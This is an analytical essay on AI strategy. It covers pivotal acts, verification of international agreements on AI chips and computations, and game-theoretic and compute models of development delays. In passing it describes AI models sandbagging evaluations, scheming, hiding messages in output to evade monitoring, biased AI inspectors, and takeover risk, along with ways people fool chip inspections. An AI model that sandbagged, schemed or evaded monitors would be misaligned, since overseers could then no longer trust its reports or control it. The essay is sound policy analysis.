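Wentworth's main objection was that Critch listed problems with acting alone but didn't compare them with the difficulty of getting all the major governments to act together. Critch replied that Wentworth was ignoring what would lead up to the act, and that nobody could build a project capable of an invasive pivotal act without causing fear and panic along the way. Wentworth answered that he had allowed for such reactions, and that aiming to act alone still raised the chance of carrying out the act "by multiple orders of magnitude".

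This is a very strong claim. Two orders of magnitude is a factor of 100, so even if a laboratory acting alone were certain to succeed, the chance of success through governments would be 1%. If the laboratory had a 10% chance, the figure for governments would be 0.1%. Wentworth gave no calculation to support the claim. Christiano argues in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* that preferring overwhelming force to ordinary policy work takes extreme confidence about the details of the political situation. He thinks someone who knew much more about government than he does might be entitled to that confidence, but that Yudkowsky does not seem to be.

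Bensinger made a related objection to the word "safer", arguing that a rule can make one project less likely to cause harm and still leave the world in more danger. His example was American regulators, who blocked COVID-19 tests early in the pandemic. This prevented harm from faulty tests but did much more harm through the lack of testing. He expects an AGI to destroy the world within a few years of the first one unless someone completes a pivotal act or process. He also expects careful projects to be slower than careless ones even before they need anyone's agreement, and each additional party that has to agree slows them further. He worries, too, that plans with many actors and layers make it hard to see which step is supposed to save the world.

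Defenders of gradual change point to engineering. Operators make a nuclear power plant safe by adding layers of protection at many points, so that a failure at one does not spread, rather than by one dramatic intervention. An armed team could have prevented the Chernobyl disaster by storming the control room and stopping the reactor, but most reactors get most of their safety from other measures. A defender of pivotal acts replied that no one can tell from such general rules whether AGI is an exception.

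In the comments on *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes*, one critic of pivotal acts gave a rough estimate of 2–5% for the chance that a planned act would be the solution. Bensinger gave about the same figure for the chance that, if the future is saved, a process is what saves it. Neither offered a model. Bensinger's figure assumes humanity survives, so it does not give the chance that a process would work if people seriously tried one. To choose between the two aims, a developer would need to know how likely humanity is to survive if the developer pursues each, including the effect of each aim on everyone else, and nobody in these exchanges estimated that.

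Some of the disagreement is only apparent. Bensinger welcomed pivotal processes and objected mainly to making pivotal acts shameful to discuss. He argued that even someone who saw only a 10% chance that an act would be necessary should want people to have thought about it beforehand. The worst consequences Critch describes come from an organisation recruiting and preparing for an attack, which is very different from a researcher working out what an attack would require. Critch does want people to stop joking ambiguously about melting chip factories, because listeners may take them seriously.

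### What the AI would have to do

A reader of *"Pivotal Act" Intentions* on another forum described the choice as a trade-off between technical and political ability, where more of one makes up for less of the other. Someone who could build a perfectly aligned AI of almost unlimited power in a basement would not need anyone's cooperation, and a ruler whom the whole world obeyed would not need the AI. Any realistic plan needs some of both abilities. Critch liked this description and added that technical ability mostly helps a party that acts alone, while political ability mostly helps people respect one another's boundaries and consent.

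The AI's tasks could be bounded at either end of this scale. To build the immune system, AI systems might repair a particular satellite's software or design an emitter to a given specification, and then stop. Either a single laboratory or fifty governments could assign these tasks.

The task would be less dangerous with the owner's consent, though. A satellite's owner who wants the repair can provide access to the code, test the result and reject it. A laboratory acting without permission needs an AI that can break into the satellite, avoid detection and keep the owner from undoing its work. Developers would least want those abilities in a system they may not have aligned. This supports Critch's argument, even if consent is hard to get.

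Like preventing people from rebuilding GPUs, watching for rogue AI has no natural end. A group of states could divide the monitoring into limited inspections, with people deciding after each one whether to order another, but the states would have to keep agreeing with one another for as long as the danger lasted.

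## Design studies of AI tasks that support agreements

A coalition of the kind Critch wants would last only if each member could tell whether the others were following the rules. A government that stops its own developers while a rival carries on in secret faces much the same danger and also loses its lead. Bounded tasks might help the parties detect violations, prove their own compliance without revealing secrets, find terms acceptable to all of them, and agree on how dangerous the technology is.

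Most of the detailed designs are for checking compliance. They focus on AI chips because chips are physical objects that few factories can make, while data and algorithms are easy to copy. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper from the research organisation RAND, divides verification into two tasks. Inspectors must confirm that the computations a country declares are the ones it ran, and that it ran no others in known or hidden data centres.

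### Registering and inspecting chips

The simplest design is a register in which owners report each chip's serial number and location, and update the entry when they sell or move the chip. Inspectors visit the declared data centres, compare a random sample of chips with the register, and may leave cameras behind to check that the chips stay there. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2024), a study by MIRI's technical governance team, Scher and Thiergart judged that a register was feasible within a year and that inspections could begin at once if governments let the inspectors in.

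Scher and Thiergart would track chips from the factory onwards and rely much less on searching for secret data centres, because fewer than twenty plants make the most advanced chips, while AI chips are hard to tell from other computers at a distance. Chips already in use are a bigger problem, because there were millions of them by 2024 and Scher and Thiergart knew of no central record of where they were.

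Avellar and Grunewald (2026), in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, work out the steps of an inspection under US export controls, which the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security enforces. Before a visit, the company sends the inspectors its export licence, a list of serial numbers, a map of the racks and the names of the staff who will show them round. The inspectors check a random sample of chips against the list, photograph them and report any differences.

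Asking for some chips back would be cheaper. The bureau would pick serial numbers at random, and the owners would have perhaps 24 to 48 hours to ship those chips to a nearby American embassy or trade office, which would check and return them. If an owner has secretly sold a tenth of its chips and the bureau asks for 30, the chance that at least one is missing is 1 − 0.9³⁰, or about 96%. If the owner has sold only one in a hundred, the chance is about 26%. Avellar and Grunewald expect little disruption, since data centres already swap out faulty chips. One American supercomputing centre replaced about 0.45% of its 1,056 advanced GPUs each year.

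Both methods compare chips with a record, so they are weak at detecting chips that were never recorded. Owners may also try to deceive the inspectors. In 2026, American prosecutors charged three men affiliated with the server maker Super Micro with conspiring to smuggle chips to China. The indictment alleges that the conspirators replaced equipment they had already shipped with non-working replica servers that carried manufacturers' labels and serial numbers. One defendant allegedly posed as an assistant from a law firm during the inspection. Avellar and Grunewald therefore want inspectors to check that the machines run.

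AI has only a small part in this design. Language models could compare licences, invoices and shipping records, which would help an agency with few staff. But AI can generate fake video, which makes remote inspections less reliable than visits.

### What a chip can report about itself

Many advanced chips contain a secret cryptographic key that allows them to be identified over a network. Inspectors can use this key to estimate where a chip is. A trusted server at a known location sends the chip a message, the chip sends back a signed reply, and the server measures the delay before the reply arrives. Signals travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond in optical fibre, so a chip whose reply arrives within 10 milliseconds is normally no more than 1,000 kilometres away. Using several servers can narrow the area further.

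Avellar and Grunewald cite a cost of under $1 million for the software and $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year for the servers. A rough prototype exists for Nvidia's H100 chip, and Nvidia is developing its own version. The Chip Security Act, a bill that would require some form of location checking on exported chips, passed the House Foreign Affairs Committee unanimously in March 2026. The method cannot track a chip in transit, because a chip can respond only when it is running and connected. It would also fail if someone extracted the key, took over the servers or manipulated the connection. Scher and Thiergart doubted that existing chips could protect their keys from a major government, and thought better chips would take at least two years.

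A chip could in principle also report what it was doing. Baker and colleagues describe chips that run only approved system software, which signs a certificate for each job stating which code and data produced which model. The chips might also block jobs that broke the rules. This would give inspectors the clearest view of any method, but they would have to rely on evidence from the chip they are inspecting. The inspecting country may not trust the companies that designed and made the chip. The technology may also have flaws. Intel reported 55 vulnerabilities found in 2024 in its own and AMD's technology for this kind of security. Engineers usually cannot repair a flaw in finished hardware, so correcting a serious one could mean replacing millions of chips.

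For these reasons, *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025), a report from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, finds more promise in separate devices placed outside the chips. New on-chip mechanisms would take several years to reach a large share of the world's chips, while engineers might build and install the separate devices in as little as several months.

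### Checking that a declared computation is the one that ran

Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026) specify a device of this kind in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*. It would sit on the cables between a data centre and the outside world.

1. The device computes a hash of everything that enters or leaves. A hash is a short string that identifies a piece of data without revealing it.
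2. Only the hashes go to the inspecting country. The country that runs the data centre keeps the data, and can watch the line to make sure that nothing else gets out.
3. The inspectors later pick some of the hashes at random, and the operator has to supply the matching data to a secure facility. It cannot substitute other data, because the hash would be different.
4. The facility repeats the computation and compares the result with the recorded output.

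If a fraction *p* of the records is false, *k* random checks find at least one false record with probability 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*. With 3,200 checks, regardless of the amount of traffic, inspectors have a 96% chance of catching an operator that falsified one record in 1,000, but a 3% chance if it falsified one in 100,000. The method is therefore much better at enforcing limits on large computations than on small ones.

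It also covers only what passes through the cables, so the inspectors need a way to account for work that stays inside the building. Scher and Thiergart suggest adding up the chips' time. For example, a data centre with 10,000 chips can do 7.2 million chip-hours of work in a 30-day month. If the inspectors can verify 95% of that, 360,000 chip-hours remain unverified. An operator would need almost 14 months to complete a forbidden training run of 5 million chip-hours using only that remainder. But twenty such data centres together could finish it in about three weeks, and Scher and Thiergart expect developers to get better at spreading one training run over many sites.

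Another check from the same study needs no access to code. Inspectors could let a group of, say, 128 chips exchange data quickly among themselves but restrict their connection to all other chips. That connection would be fast enough to carry a chatbot's answers but too slow for the chips to contribute efficiently to a large training run. This would probably need only minor changes to existing equipment, though inspectors would have to keep monitoring the site.

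Nobody has yet built the device that Cankaya and colleagues describe. They expect a demonstration to cost about as much as a small team of engineers for a few months. They assume that no other channel leads out of the building, and their design cannot yet exclude messages hidden in a model's ordinary output. Reproducing a model's output exactly is also difficult, because the same model can give slightly different results on different hardware. Harack and colleagues judged in 2025 that states could not yet verify compliance with rules about computations in data centres, but could do so after five years of serious effort, possibly sooner.

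### Inspectors that report only an agreed answer

Inspectors who repeat a rival's computation have to handle some of the rival's most valuable secrets. Suppose an international body needs to see the methods behind a new American model to review its safety. If some of the body's staff are Chinese, or secretly work for China, the United States will expect the methods to leak. In a later essay on capability restraint, Carlsmith considers this a significant obstacle to any agreement between rivals that lets development continue after a safety review. Leaks would also help secret projects that violate the agreement.

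Harack and colleagues propose a neutral data centre that both countries would build, guard and inspect together. The inspected country would load its data, which would have to match the earlier hashes, and the inspecting country would load its tests. Both could examine the program that applied the tests, but neither could see what the other had loaded. Baker and colleagues suggest that the program might release only a pass or a fail, so that very little else could leak. Some tests would have to stay secret because a test for knowledge of biological weapons may contain such knowledge, and because a country that knew the questions could train its model to pass.

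A fixed program can count the operations in a training run, but it would have more trouble deciding whether a research project is really about safety, because that takes judgement. Scher and Thiergart suggest that an AI system trusted by both sides could do such evaluations. It might read the code and records inside the neutral data centre and answer one agreed question yes or no, and the operators would then erase the system. This task is clearly bounded, and it also answers Bob's complaint about Alice's oracle, because the one-word answer would have a use under the treaty.

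The difficulty is getting both countries to trust the AI. Harack (2026), in *AI Verification*, points out that people can check ordinary code byte by byte to make sure it stores nothing it shouldn't. They cannot check a large neural network this way. One country might have trained the inspector to overlook that country's violations, or the inspector might have developed aims of its own. The countries could test it on planted violations, or each could supply an inspector and investigate when the two disagreed. Even an inspector with neither flaw would make mistakes. If it wrongly reported a violation in 1% of cases, a thousand inspections of innocent sites would produce about ten false accusations, with no reasons given. Baker and colleagues propose responding to ambiguous findings in stages, starting with a request for clarification.

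An AI inspector of this kind is still a proposal, and Scher and Thiergart say it depends on favourable developments in AI. They also suggest training AI systems to refuse work that would violate an international agreement. They thought such training would probably be feasible for 2024 systems after a few years of research, but might be about as hard as alignment for much more capable systems.

### Evidence of danger that both sides accept

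Governments that disagree about the danger will also disagree about which limits are worthwhile. Joint tests might narrow the disagreement. The nonprofit OpenMined, the UK AI Security Institute and the AI company Anthropic have demonstrated the basic method on a small scale, using a feature of some existing chips called confidential computing. The developer supplies a model and the evaluator supplies test questions, both in encrypted form. Each side reads the program that will put the questions to the model. The hardware then runs only that program and signs the result, so both sides can confirm where the result came from.

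Harack thinks companies and safety institutes could use this approach at scale today. He would not rely on it for state secrets, because its designers did not build it to withstand a determined attack by the United States or China.

A secure test can still be misleading. The developer might submit a different model from the one it uses, so the evaluators have to verify that the two are the same. The model might also perform badly on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. Scher and Thiergart add that the science of evaluation is still at an early stage, so a test that finds no danger may only mean that the evaluators didn't test for the right thing. Finding a dangerous capability is more informative. If American and Chinese evaluators both saw the same model give working instructions for a weapon, neither government could easily dismiss the finding as the other's propaganda.

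AI systems could do much of the work of producing such evidence. Carlsmith suggests using them for safety tests and forecasts, and to help build "model organisms", which are AI models that researchers deliberately give a dangerous tendency in order to study it. Forecasts are useful because people can compare them with what later happens. Nobody could check a forecast of human extinction this way, but a good record on smaller questions would give both governments some reason to believe an AI's warning about a larger one.

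### Finding terms that both sides accept

Harack and colleagues list seven choices that negotiators would face, including which stages of AI development to cover, how much certainty to demand, how long to delay inspections to protect military secrets, which older chips to exempt and where to put the neutral data centre. Having this many choices makes them cautiously optimistic, because a country that loses on one point can gain on another. If each choice had only five options, there would be 78,125 possible packages. An AI could compare all of them against each side's priorities, which diplomats could hardly do by hand.

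In 2024, Michael Henry Tessler and colleagues at Google DeepMind published the best-known experiment on AI mediation, *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, in *Science*. Small groups of people in the United Kingdom wrote down their opinions on a political or social question. A language model drafted several statements that the group might endorse, and a second model predicted how each member would rank them. The members saw the most promising drafts, chose one and criticised it, and the language model revised it. The experiments had 5,734 participants in total. Participants preferred the AI's statements to those of human mediators 56% of the time, and rated them as clearer, more informative and less biased. The members' views also tended to move closer together. The researchers found much the same in an online citizens' assembly with a representative sample of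 the British public.

The AI's advantage over human mediators was modest, though the language model was far weaker than present ones. The participants lost nothing by endorsing a compromise and had little reason to misstate their views, whereas a diplomat negotiating with a rival power may gain by hiding what their government would accept. Each government would also distrust a mediator built by the other country. The experiment is better evidence that AI can draft a fair statement of common ground than that it can find a deal between parties who bluff.

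In *AI Tools for Existential Security* (2025), Lizka Vaintrob and Owen Cotton-Barratt of the research organisation Forethought argued for building coordination tools early. In their view, AI will bring both new dangers and new means of handling them, and people can partly choose which comes first. A tool for negotiating or checking treaties may arrive some time after AI models are good enough to support it, because its developers also need suitable data, ways of measuring success and institutions willing to use it. They can start on all of these before the models are ready. When AI is advancing quickly, gaining a few months this way could mean having the tool before a dangerous system arrives. But the gain is worth much less if the governments concerned do not want to negotiate.

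### Whether these tasks need an AGI

Most of this work fails the second test, because people can do it without an AGI. They can compile a register, visit data centres and attach devices to cables. Baker and colleagues' methods also include whistleblower programmes, staff interviews and ordinary intelligence work, none of which needs new technology.

AI could still speed up the work, which matters because five years of development is too long if rivals catch up within two. Some of the unsolved problems in the RAND paper would make good bounded tasks, such as checking whether a chip's scanned layout matches its published design, or detecting code written to fool an inspection. People could test the results, and the AI would not have to act against anyone who resisted. A system well short of AGI might be enough for these tasks. But people would still have to manufacture the devices, install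 them and build the neutral data centre.

Governments would also have to want an agreement. Harack and colleagues say that without political will, AI computations will remain largely unverifiable, and Carlsmith calls political will the first and most central bottleneck. Better verification tools might increase political will somewhat. According to Baker and colleagues, lawmakers in both the United States and China appear to have retreated from stricter AI rules for fear of falling behind the other. Reliable inspections would reduce that fear, but they would not persuade a government that expects to win the AI race.

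Limits on chips would also become less effective over time. Carlsmith cites an estimate that the computing power needed for a given level of AI performance halves about every eight months. At that rate, a secret project with 10% of the leader's computing power would catch up with a paused leader in a little over two years, and one with 1% in about four and a half. Progress might slow during a pause, or AI researchers might speed it up. The parties could lower the permitted limits as algorithms improved, but secret research on algorithms is much harder to detect than a data centre. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) addresses this problem. Carlsmith thinks that enough surveillance to be highly confident no such research was happening would itself be frightening. He expects that a large coalition could use controls on computing power to hold back the most dangerous systems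 for at least a few years, but he is doubtful about decades, so on his estimate verification would postpone the risk rather than end it.

### The politics of 2026

In 2026, the idea of pacing AI development entered mainstream politics. The open letter *Pacing the Frontier* calls for tools to pace development. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* says these tools are verification technologies, which could let both countries pace automated AI development without naively trusting each other. In September, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for independent evaluators inside AI companies, coordination within the industry and global cooperation. Anthropic committed to the first.

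On 25 September, after a summit between Presidents Trump and Xi, the United States announced a channel for reporting AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" with China (Axios, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). China's statement calls it the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". The next exchange is due by November. The two governments can use the dialogue to discuss terms, but they have not announced a limit that inspectors could check.

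Four days later, Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to "self-police" AI development* (2026). The auditor could use confidential testing to examine a company's models without taking its secrets. But the accord has no legal force, so a company could refuse. On 4 October, Trump chose Jay Clayton to head a new "Super Intelligence Force", as Gizmodo reported in *Trump Names National Intelligence Director as New "Super Intelligence" Czar* (2026).

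None of this is a decision to slow down. In the same week as the accord, Trump vowed never to "stifle" AI, and had just said the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes". Governments that reject a limit today could still develop ways to check compliance with one. Baker and colleagues recommend pilot programmes, and a joint trial at a single data centre would not commit either country to slowing down.

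## Models of buying time and of ending the risk

An agreement that inspectors can enforce for only a few years will not end the acute risk period, but it may be enough if people can finish something else in those years. Which tasks are strategically sufficient therefore depends on the goal.

To delay dangerous AI by two years, a coalition might only have to count the chips in known data centres and stop the largest training runs. It could ignore any secret project that would need three years to catch up. To end the risk, it would have to stop secret projects permanently, including those in countries that later left the coalition, or protect the world so well that a careless developer could not cause a catastrophe.

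The easier goal of buying time therefore lowers *u*, the ability an AI needs to complete a sufficient task, but only for people who have a second plan. That plan may be harder to carry out than the delay.

### When a delay improves the odds

In the comparison of AI development to dealing from a deck of cards, a red ace is a superintelligence that is good for humanity and a black ace is one that is not. If 10% of the aces are red, the chance that the first ace is red is 10%, whether it comes next year or in twenty years. Slower dealing would give people extra years, which are worth a good deal to them, but it would not change humanity's long-run prospects. A card that made 90% of the aces red would greatly improve those prospects, even if the next ace came just as soon.

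A delay improves the mix only if someone uses the time to turn black aces red. Suppose that 10% of the aces are red today, that the first ace will come in two years, and that safety researchers turn 5% of the remaining black aces red each year. By the time the first ace comes, 19% of the aces will be red. A two-year delay raises this to 27%. If AI systems helped the researchers turn 30% a year, the same delay would raise the share from 56% to 78%. These rates are invented, but they show that a delay helps much more when safety work is going quickly. A task that buys time and a task that speeds up safety work may therefore be sufficient together even if neither is sufficient alone.

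A delay also makes the first ace more likely to come from a careless developer if only the careful ones slow down.

### Carlsmith's model

Carlsmith compares a developer's capability frontier, the most capable AI it has built so far, with its safety range, which extends up to the most capable AI it could deploy safely. The developer risks disaster when the frontier moves outside the range. To prevent this, it can extend the range or hold back the frontier, and either way it needs to know roughly where both are.

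AI can speed up both capabilities research and safety work. In the capabilities feedback loop, better AI systems do better AI research, which produces still better systems. In the safety feedback loop, AI systems inside the safety range do safety work that extends the range, so the developer can safely use more capable systems, which do better safety work. Carlsmith wants the safety loop to outpace the capabilities loop or restrain it. He thinks that if AI took over capabilities research while people still had to do most alignment research, developers would probably soon lose control unless they held back for a long time.

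Suppose that in this model the frontier is 60 points below the limit of the safety range and rises by 10 points a month, while safety work raises the limit by 4. The frontier passes the limit after ten months. If the developer pauses for six months and safety work continues, the limit rises by 24 points during the pause, and the frontier passes it after twenty months instead. If safety work stalls during the pause because the researchers have learned all they can from existing systems, the pause delays this by only the six months it lasts. In both cases the frontier still passes the limit eventually, unless the developer makes the limit rise at least as fast as the frontier or keeps pausing.

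Stalling is a real possibility, because a developer that holds back its frontier also gives up the more capable AI that would have helped with safety. Carlsmith accepts that the feedback then stops. This is one reason he pays so much attention to the "sweet spot", where AI is already very useful for safety but not yet able to take over. If developers can hold back for only a limited time, he thinks the sweet spot is an especially promising place to do it. An earlier pause buys time when AI can do less of the work, and a later one leaves people relying on systems that could disempower them and must choose not to. (He calls that later stage the "spicy zone".)

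He doesn't think the case for waiting until the sweet spot is conclusive. Early restraint might make later restraint easier, since governments would have practised working together and set up some of the institutions they need. People may also reasonably doubt a developer that races ahead while promising to slow down at the last moment.

A forum critic denied that safety has a feedback loop, at least in the sense that capabilities obviously do. The critic saw no reason to think that AI helps safety research as much as it helps capabilities research, or that less safety work remains. On this view, each advance in capabilities would widen the gap between capabilities and safety, and a halt would be by far the most plausible way to narrow it.

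Another participant replied with a rough estimate that a leading company might have AI systems doing 3 million years of labour per calendar year, each working at 50 times human speed. If the company gave a fifth of that labour to safety, two months would yield about as much work as 10,000 top human experts could do in eight years. On these numbers, safety work would not need an advantage over capabilities work, because even a small share of the labour would be enormous.

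But the estimate depends on AI systems being aligned well enough to try hard at work that people cannot easily check, and the critic thought this came close to assuming the conclusion. The other participant gave about a 40% chance that such systems would by default be scheming, meaning secretly pursuing their own aims. So they disagree mostly about whether developers can get the safety loop started. Even a few months could be very valuable if developers can, but more labour from scheming systems may achieve nothing.

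Wentworth objected to the quantities themselves. He argued that the most capable AI a company could deploy safely if it did everything right may be far more capable than the one it would deploy safely in practice. He also thought that the frontier and the safety range were far from independent, and doubted that it made sense to treat them separately. Carlsmith replied that he had accepted these simplifications knowingly. The model can still be used to explain what a delay is for, but the simplifications prevent anyone from using it to calculate how many months a developer needs.

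### When rivals would both hold back

A delay that depends on an agreement lasts only while the parties prefer it to racing. Carlsmith gives an example with two countries. If your country builds superintelligence first, there is a 50% chance of extinction and a 50% chance of a world order that favours your country. If the rival builds it first, there is a 60% chance of extinction and a 40% chance of an order that favours the rival. If neither rushes, the eventual risk is 10%, and the resulting order is somewhere between the other two.

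He leaves the value of each order open. Suppose extinction is worth 0, your own order 1, the rival's order *t*, and the shared order *w*, with *t* and *w* at most 1. If the rival rushes, you get 0.5 by building superintelligence first and 0.4*t* by holding back, so rushing is better. If the rival holds back, you still get 0.5 by rushing, but 0.9*w* by holding back. Holding back is then better whenever *w* is more than 0.5/0.9, or about 0.56. A country that thinks a shared order is at least 60% as good as its own therefore does better by holding back as long as its rival does too.

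The two sides' choice between holding back and rushing resembles a stag hunt, in which two hunters can catch a stag together but each can catch only a hare alone. It is stable for both sides to hold back, and also for both to rush. This differs from a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by defecting whatever the other does. The outcome depends heavily on what each side expects of the other, so a government that announces that its rival will certainly cheat may bring about the race it predicted.

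You can also calculate how much trust is required. Suppose *w* is 0.75, *t* is 0.5, and you would be first if you rushed. If the chance that the rival cheats is *q*, holding back is worth 0.2*q* + 0.675(1 − *q*), which is more than 0.5 as long as *q* is below about 37%. Even imperfect inspections could bring the chance of cheating below that level.

The agreement also has to make AI safer. If *w* is 0.75, holding back is stable only when the eventual risk is below one in three. If going slowly reduced the risk from 50% to only 40%, holding back would yield 0.45 and rushing 0.5, so the agreement would probably collapse. Safety progress during a delay therefore affects both whether the delay lasts and whether it is worthwhile.

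Carlsmith does not claim that the real situation is this favourable. The parties may hold false beliefs or have values that lead them to rush anyway. A government that puts the risk from its own AI at 5% expects a value of 0.95 from rushing. A shared order worth 0.75 would give it less, even with no risk. For such a government, evidence of danger matters more than inspections.

### How long a limit on computing power lasts

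Even if every party obeys a fixed limit on computing power, the limit becomes less effective as algorithms improve. Suppose that dangerous AI now takes *M* times as much computing power as the limit allows, and that better algorithms reduce the requirement by a factor of *a* each year. The limit then prevents dangerous AI for ln *M* / ln *a* years. If *M* is 100, that is 4.2 years when *a* is 3 and 2.6 years when *a* is 6.

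| How far the limit is below the dangerous level | Algorithms improve 1.8-fold a year | Threefold a year | Sixfold a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 3.9 years | 2.1 years | 1.3 years |
| 100 times | 7.8 years | 4.2 years | 2.6 years |
| 1,000 times | 11.8 years | 6.3 years | 3.9 years |

Carlsmith uses a halving time of eight months, from Ho and colleagues (2024), which is equivalent to a 2.8-fold improvement each year. The estimate's 95% confidence interval runs from 5 to 14 months, or from 5.3-fold to 1.8-fold a year. A limit set 100 times below the dangerous level could therefore last from under three years to almost eight. An improvement of sixfold a year is slightly outside the interval, but the estimate describes a period when people did nearly all AI research. If a pause slowed the improvement from threefold to 1.7-fold a year, the limit would last about twice as long.

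A freeze also gains more time if it starts early. Suppose that the computing power used in the largest training runs would otherwise grow 4.5-fold a year (the research organisation Epoch AI estimates four- to fivefold), and that algorithms improve threefold a year. If dangerous AI is five years away, freezing computing power at today's level postpones it by almost seven years. If it is two years away, the freeze adds only about 2.7 years. This conflicts with the advice to save restraint for the sweet spot, although AI can do more of the safety work during a later freeze. Which is better depends on how much more useful the later systems are.

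The parties could lower the limit as algorithms improved, cutting it to a third each year if the yearly improvement was threefold. In principle this would keep the margin constant. But if the limit started at 10,000 times the power of an ordinary office computer, the inspectors would have to control office computers after about eight years. The agreement would then need far more surveillance than one that covers only a few hundred large data centres.

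### What people would do with the time

MIRI's plans now depend on the longest delay. In 2017, it hoped that a limited AGI would end the acute risk period. By 2020, its leaders judged that the research push they had begun in 2017 had largely failed. In 2023, MIRI made its main goal an international agreement to halt progress towards smarter-than-human AI. It had become even less hopeful that a technical solution would come in time, while the public and policymakers had responded to its warnings better than it expected. It still thought policy work was very unlikely to succeed, but knew of no plan with better odds. If governments would not agree to a halt, MIRI wanted them at least to build an "off switch", the legal and technical capacity to impose a halt later.

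Yudkowsky and Soares would use the halt to make people more intelligent, through brain emulation or biological enhancement, and leave alignment to the enhanced people. Soares also thought this would be easier for regulators, who might find it very hard to tell when a new AI had become safe enough to build. In his view, emulation and enhancement carry much lower risks and have clearer signs of success.

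The plan no longer depends on an AGI completing a decisive task, so it avoids the conflict between safety and usefulness. Instead, it depends on governments maintaining a halt for a long time. Carlsmith expects biological enhancement to take more than a decade, even with help from AI, because researchers must develop the methods and the enhanced people must then do the work at the speed of a human brain. He doubts that a halt could last for decades. He adds that enhanced humans might also seek power, for the same reasons that people fear AI would.

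MIRI's supporters and critics argued about that last danger on a forum. One critic feared that even the kindest person, given superhuman power and running for millions of subjective years, might destroy everyone else by accident. A supporter of emulation suggested enhancing many people slowly and together, so that none of them gained much power over the others. This would lower the risk from any one person but take longer.

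Greenblatt (2025), in *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk*, considers how much time different amounts of political will would provide. Plan A needs strong international cooperation and allows ten years for safety work and a slow, controlled rise in AI capability. Under Plan B, the US government secures a lead of one to three years. Under Plan C, a leading company uses up its own lead of two to nine months. Under Plan D, there is hardly any support, and a small team inside a company works with limited computing power.

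Each plan calls for different AI tasks. With ten years, people could test AI safety research thoroughly and redo what failed. Plan C leaves so little time that AI systems would have to do most of the research, and their developers would have to trust much of it without fully checking it. Plan D needs tasks that use few resources and that a few people can supervise. The ten-year plan also needs more than a fixed limit on computing power, because if algorithms improved threefold a year, the limit would have to start about 59,000 times below the dangerous level to last ten years.

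With a short lead, the best moment to stop is uncertain. One natural point is just before AI systems become too capable for their developers to control. *distillation of the ai2040 alignment roadmap*, a summary of another strategy, considers going further before pausing, although this probably carries a substantial risk of a takeover if control methods don't keep up. For what it also calls Plan C, it concludes that developers would probably minimise the overall risk by accepting some danger early, to leave more time to make the eventual handover to AI systems safe. This is reasonable only if the extra time reduces the later risk by more than the early stages add.

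Amodei (2026) asks for something between Greenblatt's Plans B and C. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, he wants companies to improve their models more slowly so that work on preventing the risks can keep up. As quoted in The Indian Express's *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*, he says "an extra year or two" before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk, if people used the time to advance alignment. He considers present models an almost endless source of insight into how to build AI well and what goes wrong. In terms of the card deck, he expects researchers to turn black aces red quickly.

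In a June 2026 essay, Amodei wrote that if the trends of the past decade continue for only another year or two, developers will probably have what he calls "a country of geniuses in a datacenter". A delay of a year or two would roughly double the time left on that timetable.

Dario Amodei did not sign the 2023 open letter that asked laboratories to stop training more powerful systems for six months. According to *Anthropic's Dario Amodei calls for slower AI race* in The Indian Express, he thinks the models of that time were too weak to act coherently as agents or to deceive people significantly. Safety researchers would therefore have had less to study during the pause. This fits the argument for slowing down in the sweet spot, though a developer could give the same reason to put off a pause at every stage.

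Other laboratory heads supported him, but the US and Chinese governments, whose agreement matters most, did not. According to Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, Trump rejected the slowdown, and China's *Global Times* called the proposal an attempt to hold back Chinese AI and preserve American dominance. That suspicion has some basis, since Amodei also wants tighter controls on chip sales to China so that China does not overtake the United States during a slowdown.

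In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Amodei argues that the risk from AI depends on how developers build it and how societies govern it. He rejects the comparison to rolling dice with a fixed chance of disaster. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz agrees that bad practice can make the risks much worse, but objects to Anthropic's strategy of staying near the front of the race while encouraging its rivals to compete on safety. He believes that even the best practices in the industry are badly inadequate. If he is right, Anthropic's participation speeds up the race without making its outcome safe.

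### Pressure from a safe AI's own users

The side that creates a delay can shorten it, as can its rivals. In a scenario from a forum discussion, Dave launches a limited AI with UN Security Council approval, and it safely and permanently shuts down every competing project. His own side soon insists on launching a far more powerful system that will act on its own, and a worldwide electorate has to choose that system's aims in a hurry.

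Nearly all the available aims would turn out well, but one, which combines everybody's wishes after putting them on a common scale, has a flaw nobody has noticed. If it were chosen, people would live long and pleasant lives, but humanity would die out over a few dozen generations. Dave's AI doesn't warn anyone, because Dave limited it to a few well-defined tasks and discussing the choice is not one of them. That limit made the AI safer to use, but it also means that people must find the flaw themselves before the vote.

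The scenario assumes pressure to hurry, so it cannot show that such pressure is likely, but there would be obvious reasons for it. Amodei begins his call for a slowdown by saying that AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years, and that his father died of a disease that doctors learned to cure a few years later. Many people with sick relatives would want a safe AI's owners to move faster. A project that removed all its competitors would still need a way to resist pressure from its own supporters, and probably a public explanation of what it was waiting for.

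### What waiting costs

Carlsmith discusses a 2026 analysis by Bostrom that counts only the interests of people now alive. Bostrom assumes that a safe superintelligence would greatly lengthen and improve their lives, so each year of delay means some of them will miss those benefits. He concludes that even a perfectly run slowdown should usually last a few years at most. This conclusion can hold even if launching today would carry a 99% risk of death, because the best length of delay depends on how fast that risk is falling.

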